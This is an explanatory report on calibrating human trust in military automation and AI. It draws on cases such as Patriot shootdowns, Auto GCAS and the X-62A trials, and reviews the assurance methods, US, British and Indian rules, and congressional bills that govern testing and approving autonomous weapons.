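Moral choices provoke a different kind of distrust. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reports nine studies in which people disliked leaving such decisions to machines in medicine, law, driving and war, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. More accurate software would not remove that objection. The Israeli personnel who rejected a targeting program's advice more often when a strike risked heavy collateral damage may have felt a similar aversion, or they may have wanted more certainty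 before a graver decision.

Officers' trust also depends on how an armed force plans to use a system. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at American war colleges and found that they trusted AI-enabled weapons more when a human supervised them. However, these officers were judging imagined weapons, and the Patriot crews also supervised their systems.

People can also fail to use good information from a machine without distrusting it. Before the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. Ding notes that the display did not show whether an aircraft was gaining or losing height, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a fight. Trusting the system more would not have made this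 easier. An engineer with combat experience had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that showed changes in height, but he was overruled. The crew may also have been reading the height of another aircraft, because the computer appears to have given the airliner a new track number without alerting them.

### Why one design does not suit everyone

Designers usually adjust a display to the average user, but real users may not match that average. The Army Research Laboratory found that people who worked with an automated driver in a simulator fell into distinct groups that differed in personality, response to uncertainty and initial trust. A warning that makes a complacent operator check the screen might lead a wary one to switch the automation off. Complacency towards machines made a similar difference in one of Wright's RoboLeader experiments.

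To correct misplaced trust by adapting the display to each operator, the software would need a measure of that trust, and the available measures are poor. Konaev and colleagues list questionnaires, brain recordings, facial expressions and whether people take the system's advice. An operator may frown because of glare on the screen rather than distrust, and people sometimes follow advice they do not trust. Even a good measure would not show whether an operator's trust was too high or too low unless the software also had an estimate of its own reliability in that situation. With that estimate, the software could display its reliability to the operator without measuring trust at all.

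Differences in trust between allies are harder to design for. Konaev and colleagues warn that a joint operation could suffer if one country's commanders trust a system and another's don't, even if each side follows its own procedures correctly.

### Requiring the operator's consent

The Army eventually replaced putting Patriot launchers on standby with a setting called Weapon Safe. Operators have to consent explicitly before Patriot fires, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With this change, an order to get ready no longer amounts to an order to fire.

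A consent button does much less to guard against a false classification that the operator believes. The pilots in the simulator shut down their engines deliberately. The button lets the operator refuse, but she also needs time, a reason to doubt and another source of information. For this reason the Army also tried adding a coordination centre to Patriot battalions, so that the decision would no longer rest with two people in a van. It had to be shown that the centre gave a better picture and could do so quickly enough.

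### Training people on failures

After 2003, the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army accepted that the system is not always right. But the courses did not get much longer. In a 2006 test of new software, friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent". In 2017, Hawley wrote that they still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

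That pattern suggests that crews learned to recognise the failures they had practised, but not failures in general. Hawley's team therefore tried deliberate practice, in which expert instructors take trainees through cases that stretch their skills. A demonstration with members of a working Patriot unit went well, but it did not measure whether the crews would shoot down fewer friendly aircraft in war. The Army bought more of the training equipment but did little to adopt the method, and it kept moving people to new posts before they became proficient, which Hawley estimates takes several years of full-time work.

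Lack of training remains a problem. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from a nearby American carrier and narrowly missed another. Navy investigators blamed a rapid series of mistakes as well as a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

Training on failures can also make an operator trust a system too little. An instructor has to plant far more failures than she would meet in service, since otherwise she might see none in training. If one alarm in five is false in the simulator but only one in 500 is false in the field, she may begin service too suspicious of the alarms. She needs to learn what failures look like and, separately, how often they happen in each kind of situation.

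### Making people think first

Another approach is to slow people down, or have them reach their own judgement before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested both in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to wait for the AI's advice, some had to decide before seeing it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for those who enjoy hard thinking.

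Holbrook's participants also made their own decision first, but they usually changed it when the robot disagreed. An independent judgement is therefore not enough if people abandon it when a system disagrees. The initial judgement does leave a record of the disagreement, which could prompt a second person to review the case.

Delay is practical for a planning cell with an hour to choose a route, or for analysts compiling a target list. It is much less practical for a crew that believes a missile will hit them in a minute. For them, any extra thinking has to happen beforehand, when someone decides which tracks the system may engage and what checks it must pass.

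### Making people responsible

Armed forces often respond to an accident by reminding people that they are accountable. In the simulator study, telling some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the experiment, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable, so it does not show that an armed force could make pilots feel accountable by ordering them to.

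Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, look to military aviation as a model, where crews train throughout the year and examiners assess them continuously. They propose monitoring the operators of AI systems as well as the systems, teaching soldiers how they come to trust a system too much or too little, and introducing new systems gradually. They warn that people may offset a safety improvement by taking more risks, citing drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and closer to the car in front. Research on road safety suggests that teaching people about this tendency helps them correct it, but nobody has yet shown that it does the same for weapon crews.

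## What have flight trials and field use shown?

The US Air Force's Auto GCAS, which is designed to stop aircraft from flying into the ground, is the best evidence that people come to trust dependable machines. It does this one job well, and cockpit video shows it saving lives. However, F-16 pilots could switch it off, and some units did so early on.

### Counting the saves

Auto GCAS has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, according to *Auto GCAS* by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system. The head of Lockheed's Israeli branch repeated these figures in December 2026 when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Official counts are slightly lower but may be older. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counted 10 aircraft and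 11 pilots after a save in July 2020. AFRL's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system. In two cases over Nevada in 2020, pilots who had passed out regained consciousness while the jet was pulling up and helped to recover it. The Air Force Safety Center concluded that their actions alone would have come too late, according to Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*. F-22 fighters carry a different version of the system. The Safety Center counts three saves for that version and Lockheed counts one, according to EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded a warning, and the disoriented pilot recovered the aircraft himself.

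A count of saves also leaves out how often the system failed to act or acted when it shouldn't have. The test record provides better evidence on failures to act. By autumn 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were like the ones pilots would need in service, they rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 560 with 95 percent confidence.

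### How F-16 pilots came to trust it

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a set of US Air Force slides for accident investigators, reports that engineers had been working on the system since at least 1983 and that pilots resisted it fiercely despite its potential to save their lives. Pilots mainly worried about interference, because a system that seizes the controls during a low attack run could ruin the attack.

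Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did most to win their trust, followed by knowing that the system was reliable. Earlier collision-avoidance systems judged danger by height above the ground, whereas Auto GCAS uses the time left before a recovery becomes impossible. In the test dives that set its threshold, pilots also rated their anxiety as they pulled up, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to.

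It also helped that the recovery is the same wings-level pull-up that pilots learn in training, and that the head-up display warns them before the system acts. Two arrowheads on the display, called chevrons, move towards each other as the jet nears the point where the system will take over.

Test pilots had seen the system work many times, but most squadron pilots had not. Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at AFRL, and his colleagues followed squadron pilots for three years from 2015. The table shows the results from *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021).

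| Year | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Had experienced an activation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | about 10% | Highly variable, moderate at best |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | about 20% | Moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | about 34% | Very high among all pilots |

*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that pilots' trust in the system was moderate at best, even though its clean test record was already several years old when the study began. In the first year, pilots knew little about the system and were often confused about it. Early errors had made them uncertain, and both good and bad stories were going round the squadrons. Explaining what had gone wrong helped, and trust held up better when pilots attributed a fault to hardware.

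The turning point came in the second year, with the video of the student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016. By the third year, Lyons said, it had become "kind of legendary". According to Air Force Reserve Command, the student and his instructor also visited the test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base in California. They met the testers in an auditorium named after a squadron pilot who had flown into the ground in 2001 in a jet without the system.

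The Air Force also told pilots to practice in training with a related function, which lets a disoriented pilot press a button to make the jet recover itself. Pilots could then feel the recovery before they needed it. In the second year, pilots grew concerned about a new kind of nuisance activation, but their trust still rose. By the third year a fix was on its way, and in the meantime pilots understood when the problem would occur and could override the system.

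Lyons names performance as the main driver of trust in the second year, which partly supports the engineers' view. But good performance changed pilots' minds only when they saw it, felt it or heard about it from people they knew. One video seems to have built more trust than 1,670 successful test recoveries did. Fortunately, the system deserved that trust, but a video of one success doesn't show how often a system fails, and could just as easily make people trust a bad one.

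The study had no comparison group, and AFRL had helped develop the system it was studying. The number of pilots who answered the survey fell by almost half, so some of the rise in trust may be due to which pilots kept answering. Even so, the interviews were consistent with the survey, and the pilots' growing direct experience could plausibly explain the change.

Pilots can also trust a safety system too much. Lyons and colleagues warned in 2015 that the chevrons, which show a pilot how close he is to the ground, might tempt him to fly lower or use the system as a combat tool. Ho and colleagues likewise found that the chevrons could change how pilots flew, but judged that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. By the third year, squadrons had built the chevrons into training for strafing, in which a pilot dives to fire at targets on the ground. Lyons does not report whether anyone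 took more risks as a result.

The organisation around the system mattered too. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) studied the engineers who built it and credited its success partly to how closely the engineers' culture matched that of the test pilots. Lyons's team passed squadron pilots' complaints to engineers, who used them to improve the system. Patriot's operators, by contrast, gave their views when it was too late to change the design. The US Navy is now preparing to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. A survey of those pilots in their first year with the system would show how much its good record leads people who had not used it before to trust it.

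### An AI in a dogfight

Pilots can learn what to expect from Auto GCAS because it always makes the same manoeuvre, whereas an agent that has learned to fight chooses among thousands. In 2019 DARPA began the Air Combat Evolution programme to find out whether pilots would trust such an agent in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) describes the larger aim as preparing pilots to lead teams of drones. DARPA's stated goal was to "increase trust in combat autonomy", which is different from calibrating trust to the agent's reliability.

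Dogfighting is a good place to start because it is largely a problem of geometry, limited by what the aircraft and pilot can physically do (*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, 2024). In 2020, eight companies entered agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a tournament of simulated dogfights. The winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights. The simulation gave the agent its opponent's exact position, an advantage that no real aircraft has.

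The programme then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and fly under the control of experimental software. It flew against simulated opponents at first, then in September 2023 against a real F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the two jets had begun with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finally flown nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights.

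DARPA did not say which aircraft won, but it reported that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. That is very fast for aviation, and it means the early and later flights tested different software.

The X-62A flights showed that a learning agent can manoeuvre close to a crewed jet without breaking safety rules. They are much weaker evidence of how such an agent would perform in war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the aircraft does not use real-world sensors or face jamming, similar interference or uncooperative opponents, and has flown only air-to-air missions. In 2023 its opponent was a colleague following an agreed test plan.

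In September 2024, engineers used the X-62A to test a run-time safety filter, which blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller as the jet nears a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter succeeded at all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human flew these tests, although an AI can also fly the aircraft. The result is encouraging, but even if the test points had been random trials, 14 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 19 percent.

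### Measuring trust by what pilots do

Pilots may say they trust an AI but watch it so closely that they have no attention left for anything else. The Air Combat Evolution programme therefore also tried to measure trust from pilots' behaviour and physiology. At the University of Iowa, pilots flew in a two-seat L-29 jet with sensors that recorded their physiological responses and where they turned their heads. According to *Automating Flight Control*, the AI generated commands and a safety pilot carried them out.

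Highland and Schnell, in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, recorded three signs of pilots' trust in the AI during live flight: when they disengaged it, how much they cross-checked it, and how hard they were working mentally. They checked these measures against questionnaires. Unlike a questionnaire after landing, the measures could track trust in real time.

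They could not yet show whether the trust was justified, which Highland and Schnell left for later work. Suppose a pilot takes over from the AI in 3 of 20 dogfights. If the AI was about to make a dangerous mistake in exactly those three, her trust was perfectly calibrated. If it was flying well in all 20, she trusted it too little, and if it was making dangerous mistakes in six, she trusted it too much. The number of takeovers is the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart, researchers need to know what the AI would have done next. They can sometimes work this out by replaying the fight in a simulator.

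In a related experiment, Smith and Schnell, in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested an aid that managed pilots' attention while they did combat tasks and an autonomous agent seemed to fly the aircraft. With the aid, pilots performed better, trusted the agent more and had a lower mental workload. Because the agent's control was simulated, the result is mainly about how pilots divide their attention and doesn't show how well they would catch a real agent's mistakes.

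Trust can also change over a much longer period than one flight. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 200 hours of test flights from 2021 to 2023 with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. It argues that a fixed list of factors is too static, because changes in those factors alter both how much crews trust the aircraft and how much trust they need before relying on it. For instance, a crew might let the software fly at altitude but take over near the ground.

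### Uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force wants one pilot to command several uncrewed jets, which would carry extra missiles, jam radars and enter airspace too dangerous for people, according to Aviation Today's *Global Aviation Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence (AVN)* (2026). The Air Force calls them Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The first two designs, from General Atomics and Anduril, made their first flights in August and October 2025, and in February 2026 the programme began testing how to integrate weapons, as the Air Force Safety Center noted. These tests are steps towards proving that the aircraft work, but they do not show how pilots will use them in combat.

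In interviews with more than 160 F-16 and F-22 pilots, the main concerns about a robotic wingman were the extra workload, its reliability and the lack of a human decision-maker in its cockpit. Their concerns about a system to prevent mid-air collisions were narrower, mostly about interference and reliability. Auto GCAS therefore shows only part of what a wingman would need. A good safety record might settle doubts about reliability, but it would not reduce the pilot's workload or provide a human decision-maker in the wingman's cockpit.

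An experiment by Lyons and colleagues offers some reassurance about supervising several drones. In laboratory studies, one unreliable machine can lower people's trust in the reliable ones beside it, but the fighter pilots in this experiment kept trusting the reliable drones, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*. Giving the drones different names and apparent capabilities made no difference. Lyons cautioned that this was a single study that others should repeat, and recommended testing such theories on people other than students.

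In May and June 2025, an AI agent from the German company Helsing flew a Gripen E, a current Swedish fighter, in three test flights. It practised beyond-visual-range combat, in which aircraft fire at opponents the pilots can't see, and signalled when the pilot should shoot. On the last flight, the opponent was a real Gripen. A safety pilot was on board, as in the X-62A. The account comes from Helsing and Saab, which makes the aircraft, and does not include failure data or pilot surveys like those for Auto GCAS.

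### Drone boats that stopped

Reuters reported that a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California in 2025, and another drone boat ran into its side and vaulted over the deck. In an earlier accident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the problems to both software faults and human error.

In another trial that May, more than a dozen drone boats stopped responding to commands and sat idle in the water, The Wall Street Journal reported. Idling was a fail-safe, but a boat that stops in front of other vessels endangers them, and sailors warned afterwards of a risk to life. Reliable software in each boat would have helped, as would a procedure for telling nearby crews what a stalled boat would do and who could restart it.

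These are press accounts of accidents and do not count the trials that went well, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from them. The US programmes also put people close to unfinished machines. Crews who spend their first months rescuing a system may still distrust it after its faults are gone, as did people who saw the Army's robotic mule make a mistake.

### When the link to the operator fails

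An operator can correct an unreliable drone only while she can communicate with it. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres before the target. Some drones therefore carry software that, once the operator marks a target on her screen, keeps the camera on it and steers the rest of the way even if the signal disappears. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that this could raise the hit rate from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. These are estimates from the battlefield, where weather, targets and crews vary, not results from a controlled trial.

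Such a gain gives crews a strong reason to use the software, but they cannot predict from it which targets the software will lose. If a tank drives behind a civilian lorry and the software starts following the lorry, an operator without a signal cannot see the mistake or stop the drone, so she has to decide before she loses contact whether to trust the tracker.

Daniels (2026) argues in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the US military should expect poor or no connectivity in most future operations. If he is right, many of the safeguards that depend on a supervisor will be missing when they are most needed. When the link fails, the supervisor's display receives no data, and a weapon with a human on the loop becomes one with the human out of the loop unless its designers have made it stop.

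Daniels treats building trust as separate from acquiring the technology, and says the technology is advancing faster than the authorities, testing and training that troops need to trust it. He recommends testing AI against battlefield conditions absent from its training data, settling who has authority over a system throughout its life, and teaching troops to use it with "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt". The last phrase addresses too much doubt but not too little, which was the problem with the Patriot crews of 2003. Companies that sell AI to armed forces supported the report, though the Atlantic Council keeps control of its contents.

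He also looks to two companies that have had to win over civilian users, the tractor maker John Deere and the car maker Tesla. Based on their experience, he recommends managing the introduction of autonomous functions carefully and using customers' feedback to improve later versions. The Air Force did something similar when it took F-16 pilots' complaints about nuisance activations to the engineers. But while a farmer can inspect the field the next morning to see whether the tractor missed a row, a drone crew that lost its signal may never find out what the drone hit. The armed force has to collect that information another way and pass it on.

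### Faster updates

The Pentagon has made feedback from users central to its planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that when Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026, he promised to link operators with entrepreneurs in fast cycles of adaptation and to create new military specialties and career paths for autonomous warfare. Vincent also reports that a later memo set a 4 December deadline for directing the services on robotics careers. The command is due to begin operating by October 2027.

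Specialist careers could fix a weakness Hawley found in Patriot units, where the Army moved people to new posts before they became proficient. Fast updates also help if they fix what crews complain about. But F-16 pilots had three years to get used to a recovery manoeuvre that stayed the same, while a crew whose drone changes its behaviour every few weeks will find part of what they have learned out of date each time. For example, if an operator has learned that her drone circles when it loses its link, someone needs to tell her when an update makes it fly home instead.

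## Who vouches for a system before it is used?

An operator whose drone gets new software every few weeks cannot retest it each time. She usually can't see its code or training data, so she depends on the company that made it, the people who tested it and the commander who ordered her to use it. The company knows how it trained the drone's neural network, the testers know how the drone behaved on their range, and the commander knows the area where she will fly it. Before she relies on the drone, someone has to put this knowledge together and take responsibility for the result.

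### From test results to a clearance

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways vouch for a system with an assurance case, a document that makes a claim about the system, presents the evidence, and argues that the evidence supports the claim. A good one also lists the remaining doubts. The argument is necessary because test results support a claim only under certain assumptions. For example, 299 successful river crossings in a dry week provide very little evidence of how a system will perform in a flood.

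In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building such a case for a component that uses machine learning. Each of its six stages produces some of the evidence and part of the argument.

Suppose an army wants its uncrewed trucks to stop for vehicles on a desert track. A truck travelling at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop, so the engineers require its camera software to detect any vehicle while it is still at least 60 metres away.

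| AMLAS stage | What the engineers do | A doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Limit the claim to open desert, a dry track, speeds up to 20 m/s and a sun at least 20 degrees above the horizon | A sandstorm can arrive within these limits |
| Requirements | Allow fewer than 1 missed vehicle in 100 encounters, including vehicles half hidden by dust | Soft sand may lengthen the stopping distance |
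| Data | Collect desert images and divide them into sets for training, for the developers' own checks and for final verification | The images include few burnt-out or camouflaged vehicles |
| Training | Train the network and record each design choice | The developers may have tuned it to their own checks |
| Verification | Have a separate team test it on 473 new encounters, with one miss | All the encounters took place on one range in one season |
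| Deployment | Install it in the truck, test it with the real camera and decide what happens when it fails | Dirt will build up on the lens |

One miss in 473 encounters is just enough to support, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that the truck misses at most 1 vehicle in 100, if the encounters resemble those it will have in service. But even that miss rate may be too high. A truck that misses 1 vehicle in 100 and meets 100 vehicles a month has a 63 percent chance of missing at least one that month. Someone with authority has to decide whether to accept that risk, add a radar, lower the speed limit or keep a driver in the cab.

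If she accepts it, the clearance should state the software version and repeat the limits in the first row of the table. The daylight limit means only that nobody has shown that the detector works at night. A soldier who knows the limits can take over before sunset, and the truck can enforce some of them with a clock and a position sensor.

An assurance case can also give false comfort, because the people who write it usually want the system to pass. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40 percent of the hazards unresolved. One defence is to have an independent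 reviewer look for reasons the claim might be false.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons, requires much of the evidence that an assurance case would contain, though it does not call for one by name. Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. Once a weapon is in service, its owners must keep collecting data and test whether any changes have weakened critical safety features. They must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

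The controls must show clearly which actions the operator takes and which the machine takes. Patriot crews lacked that clarity in 2003, if Hawley's account of the order to ready the launchers is right. The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained in what the weapon can do, and periodically review whether that training covers the weapon's limits under enemy action.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before fielding, they must verify that the training, controls and test results are adequate and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

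Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review but must still be tested. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided the weapons target objects rather than people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, protecting a base from missiles, seems to qualify. The exemption makes sense because such attacks leave little time for human decisions, but it lets the class of weapon with the best-known friendly-fire record enter service without the three signatures.

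Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too, and Tan points out that some weapons count as semi-autonomous only because of how armed forces choose to use them. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly find and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. According to Tan, both the drone's design and standard operating procedure require this step. Commanders may not drop the step without approval under the directive, but the procedure works only if people follow it in combat.

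An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change "substantially", but the directive does not define that term. If a drone's software is updated often, no single update may seem substantial, yet after a year the software may have little in common with the version officials approved. The directive also sets no maximum failure rate. It calls for unintended attacks to fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and officials decide what is acceptable.

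The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders have had little chance to see how the process works. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since legislated on notification of waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

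### Britain and India

Britain's rules are broader than the American directive, which covers only weapons. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI throughout the department, from office software to weapons. Each major part of the department must have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Teams must assess a project's ethical risks as well as its safety, and refer the most serious risks to more senior people.

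This approach covers systems that the American directive does not, and gives the operator of a targeting program somebody to hold responsible. But a senior officer who answers for hundreds of projects cannot examine each one closely, so the approach relies heavily on teams describing their own risks honestly.

India's armed forces launched a framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in October 2024, developed with the country's defence research organisation. It gives developers and evaluators criteria for each of five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It is more a guide to assessment than an approval system like the American one, in which three officials can stop a weapon.

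For the truck's detector, an Indian evaluator could use the framework to check whether the desert images were representative. The British rules would also require someone to take responsibility for the risk of a missed vehicle. In the United States, ordinary test and safety rules would apply to the truck, but the directive would not unless the Army mounted a gun on it. There is little public evidence on whether any of these approaches reduces failures in service.

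### When the maker gives a warning

Companies normally argue that the systems they sell work, but in February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, said that the best current AI models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He said the company would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. He did not rule out fully autonomous weapons permanently, and offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable.

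The Pentagon said that it would use AI for any lawful purpose, and that the government, not a supplier, decides which lawful uses to pursue. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court.

Both sides had a point, partly because they were answering different questions. A government cannot easily plan a war around software whose maker may object to a mission, and voters can remove a government but not a company's executives. But a use can be lawful in principle and still be more than a system can do reliably. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of a weapon and, separately, evidence from tests. Legality and reliability overlap when a weapon is too unreliable to be aimed lawfully.

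The company's warning was not an assurance case either. Amodei's statement gave no failure rates for a particular weapon in particular conditions, and Anthropic lacks the Pentagon's knowledge of how a weapon would operate. The warning is still good evidence because Anthropic knows the model, and especially because the warning went against the company's commercial interest. Models have improved since February, so the claim needs to be tested again for each new one. A court ruling on whether the Pentagon was entitled to penalise the company would not establish how often Claude would mistake a lorry for a tank.

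In October 2026 a bipartisan group of senators proposed reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The defence act for fiscal 2026 already contained a framework for assessing AI models, which the Institute for Law & AI counts among the act's notable provisions. Such rules could give the Pentagon evidence about a model without leaving the decision to its maker.

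### A rewrite and a defence bill

The White House's June memorandum, NSPM-11, calls for "rigorous oversight" of military AI, but Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that it does not specify who should provide that oversight or what it would involve. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. No revised version appears to have become public by early December, so it is unclear what, if anything, has changed.

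The short deadline worried Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced the human judgement that commanders could exercise. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that he doubted the department had sufficiently analysed the dangers to its own troops. Cutting the time for tests does not reduce the number of trials needed to support a claim, though there is a case for speed, since a two-year review may approve a drone that enemy jamming has already made useless.

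In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 that would write the existing review process into law. The process is now set by a directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite without Congress. The bill would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, give operators a way to stop an attack, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also forbid the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

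Another provision, which may be the most useful one for operators, would create a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Patriot's tests and exercises had exposed faults before 2003, but crews could learn from them only if somebody passed the results on. Near misses are especially valuable because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone. The repository would work only if units reported their mistakes, which they are less likely to do if they expect punishment.

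The draft would ban lethal force by autonomous systems "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). How strict the ban is depends on the phrase "appropriate levels", which comes from the directive and is not defined there. Tan reports that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances.

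That is reasonable, but it does not settle hard cases. Tan imagines a commander who sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The commander exercised judgement about the formation, but it is unclear whether that judgement covers searching for individual tanks that may have belonged to it.

The House addressed decision-support software, which the directive leaves out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House version would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, including systems that develop targets.

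On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its own bill and the one the House had passed in July. The text still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Negotiators can rewrite or drop a committee's provisions, so the June wording on autonomous weapons is a proposal, not law.

### Who tests the testers' claims

All of these rules depend on people with the time and skill to check the evidence. Since the 1980s, the Pentagon has had an office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to judge whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. The office is separate from the service buying the weapon and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. Its duties under Directive 3000.09 include overseeing test standards for autonomous weapons, approving test plans for major programmes and setting standards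 for the data that units collect after fielding.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Critics, including Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that such a small office might not be able to oversee testing properly.

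Some duplication probably existed, since the services have their own test agencies. But a second check is useful because it repeats some of the work. Project Maven's testers, for example, caught a supplier's bad update. The savings are also less than 0.05 percent of the defence budget, so a single failed weapon programme could cost more. Learning systems make the cuts harder to justify because they need retesting whenever their software or surroundings change.

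The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports, but the Senate committee's draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy that adapts. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on the office's deputy directors and annual reports, regional test hubs, and an alternative route for testing selected programmes.

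The Senate committee also wanted to give the planned drone command "some test and evaluation authorities", a staff member told Breaking Defense (2026). A command that uses the drones would know which conditions matter and could report faults quickly. But it would also be under pressure to field them, so it would be judging evidence about weapons it already wanted.

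## Does the technical approach leave out the human side of trust?

Human institutions test and approve military systems, but most defence research on trust has concentrated on the machine. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev and colleagues argue that technical features such as transparency and reliability are necessary for trust but not sufficient. People differ, behave unpredictably under stress and leave for other posts, so one crew's trust in a system may not carry over to the next crew. Konaev and colleagues therefore want more research on how soldiers come to trust machines, especially outside the laboratory.

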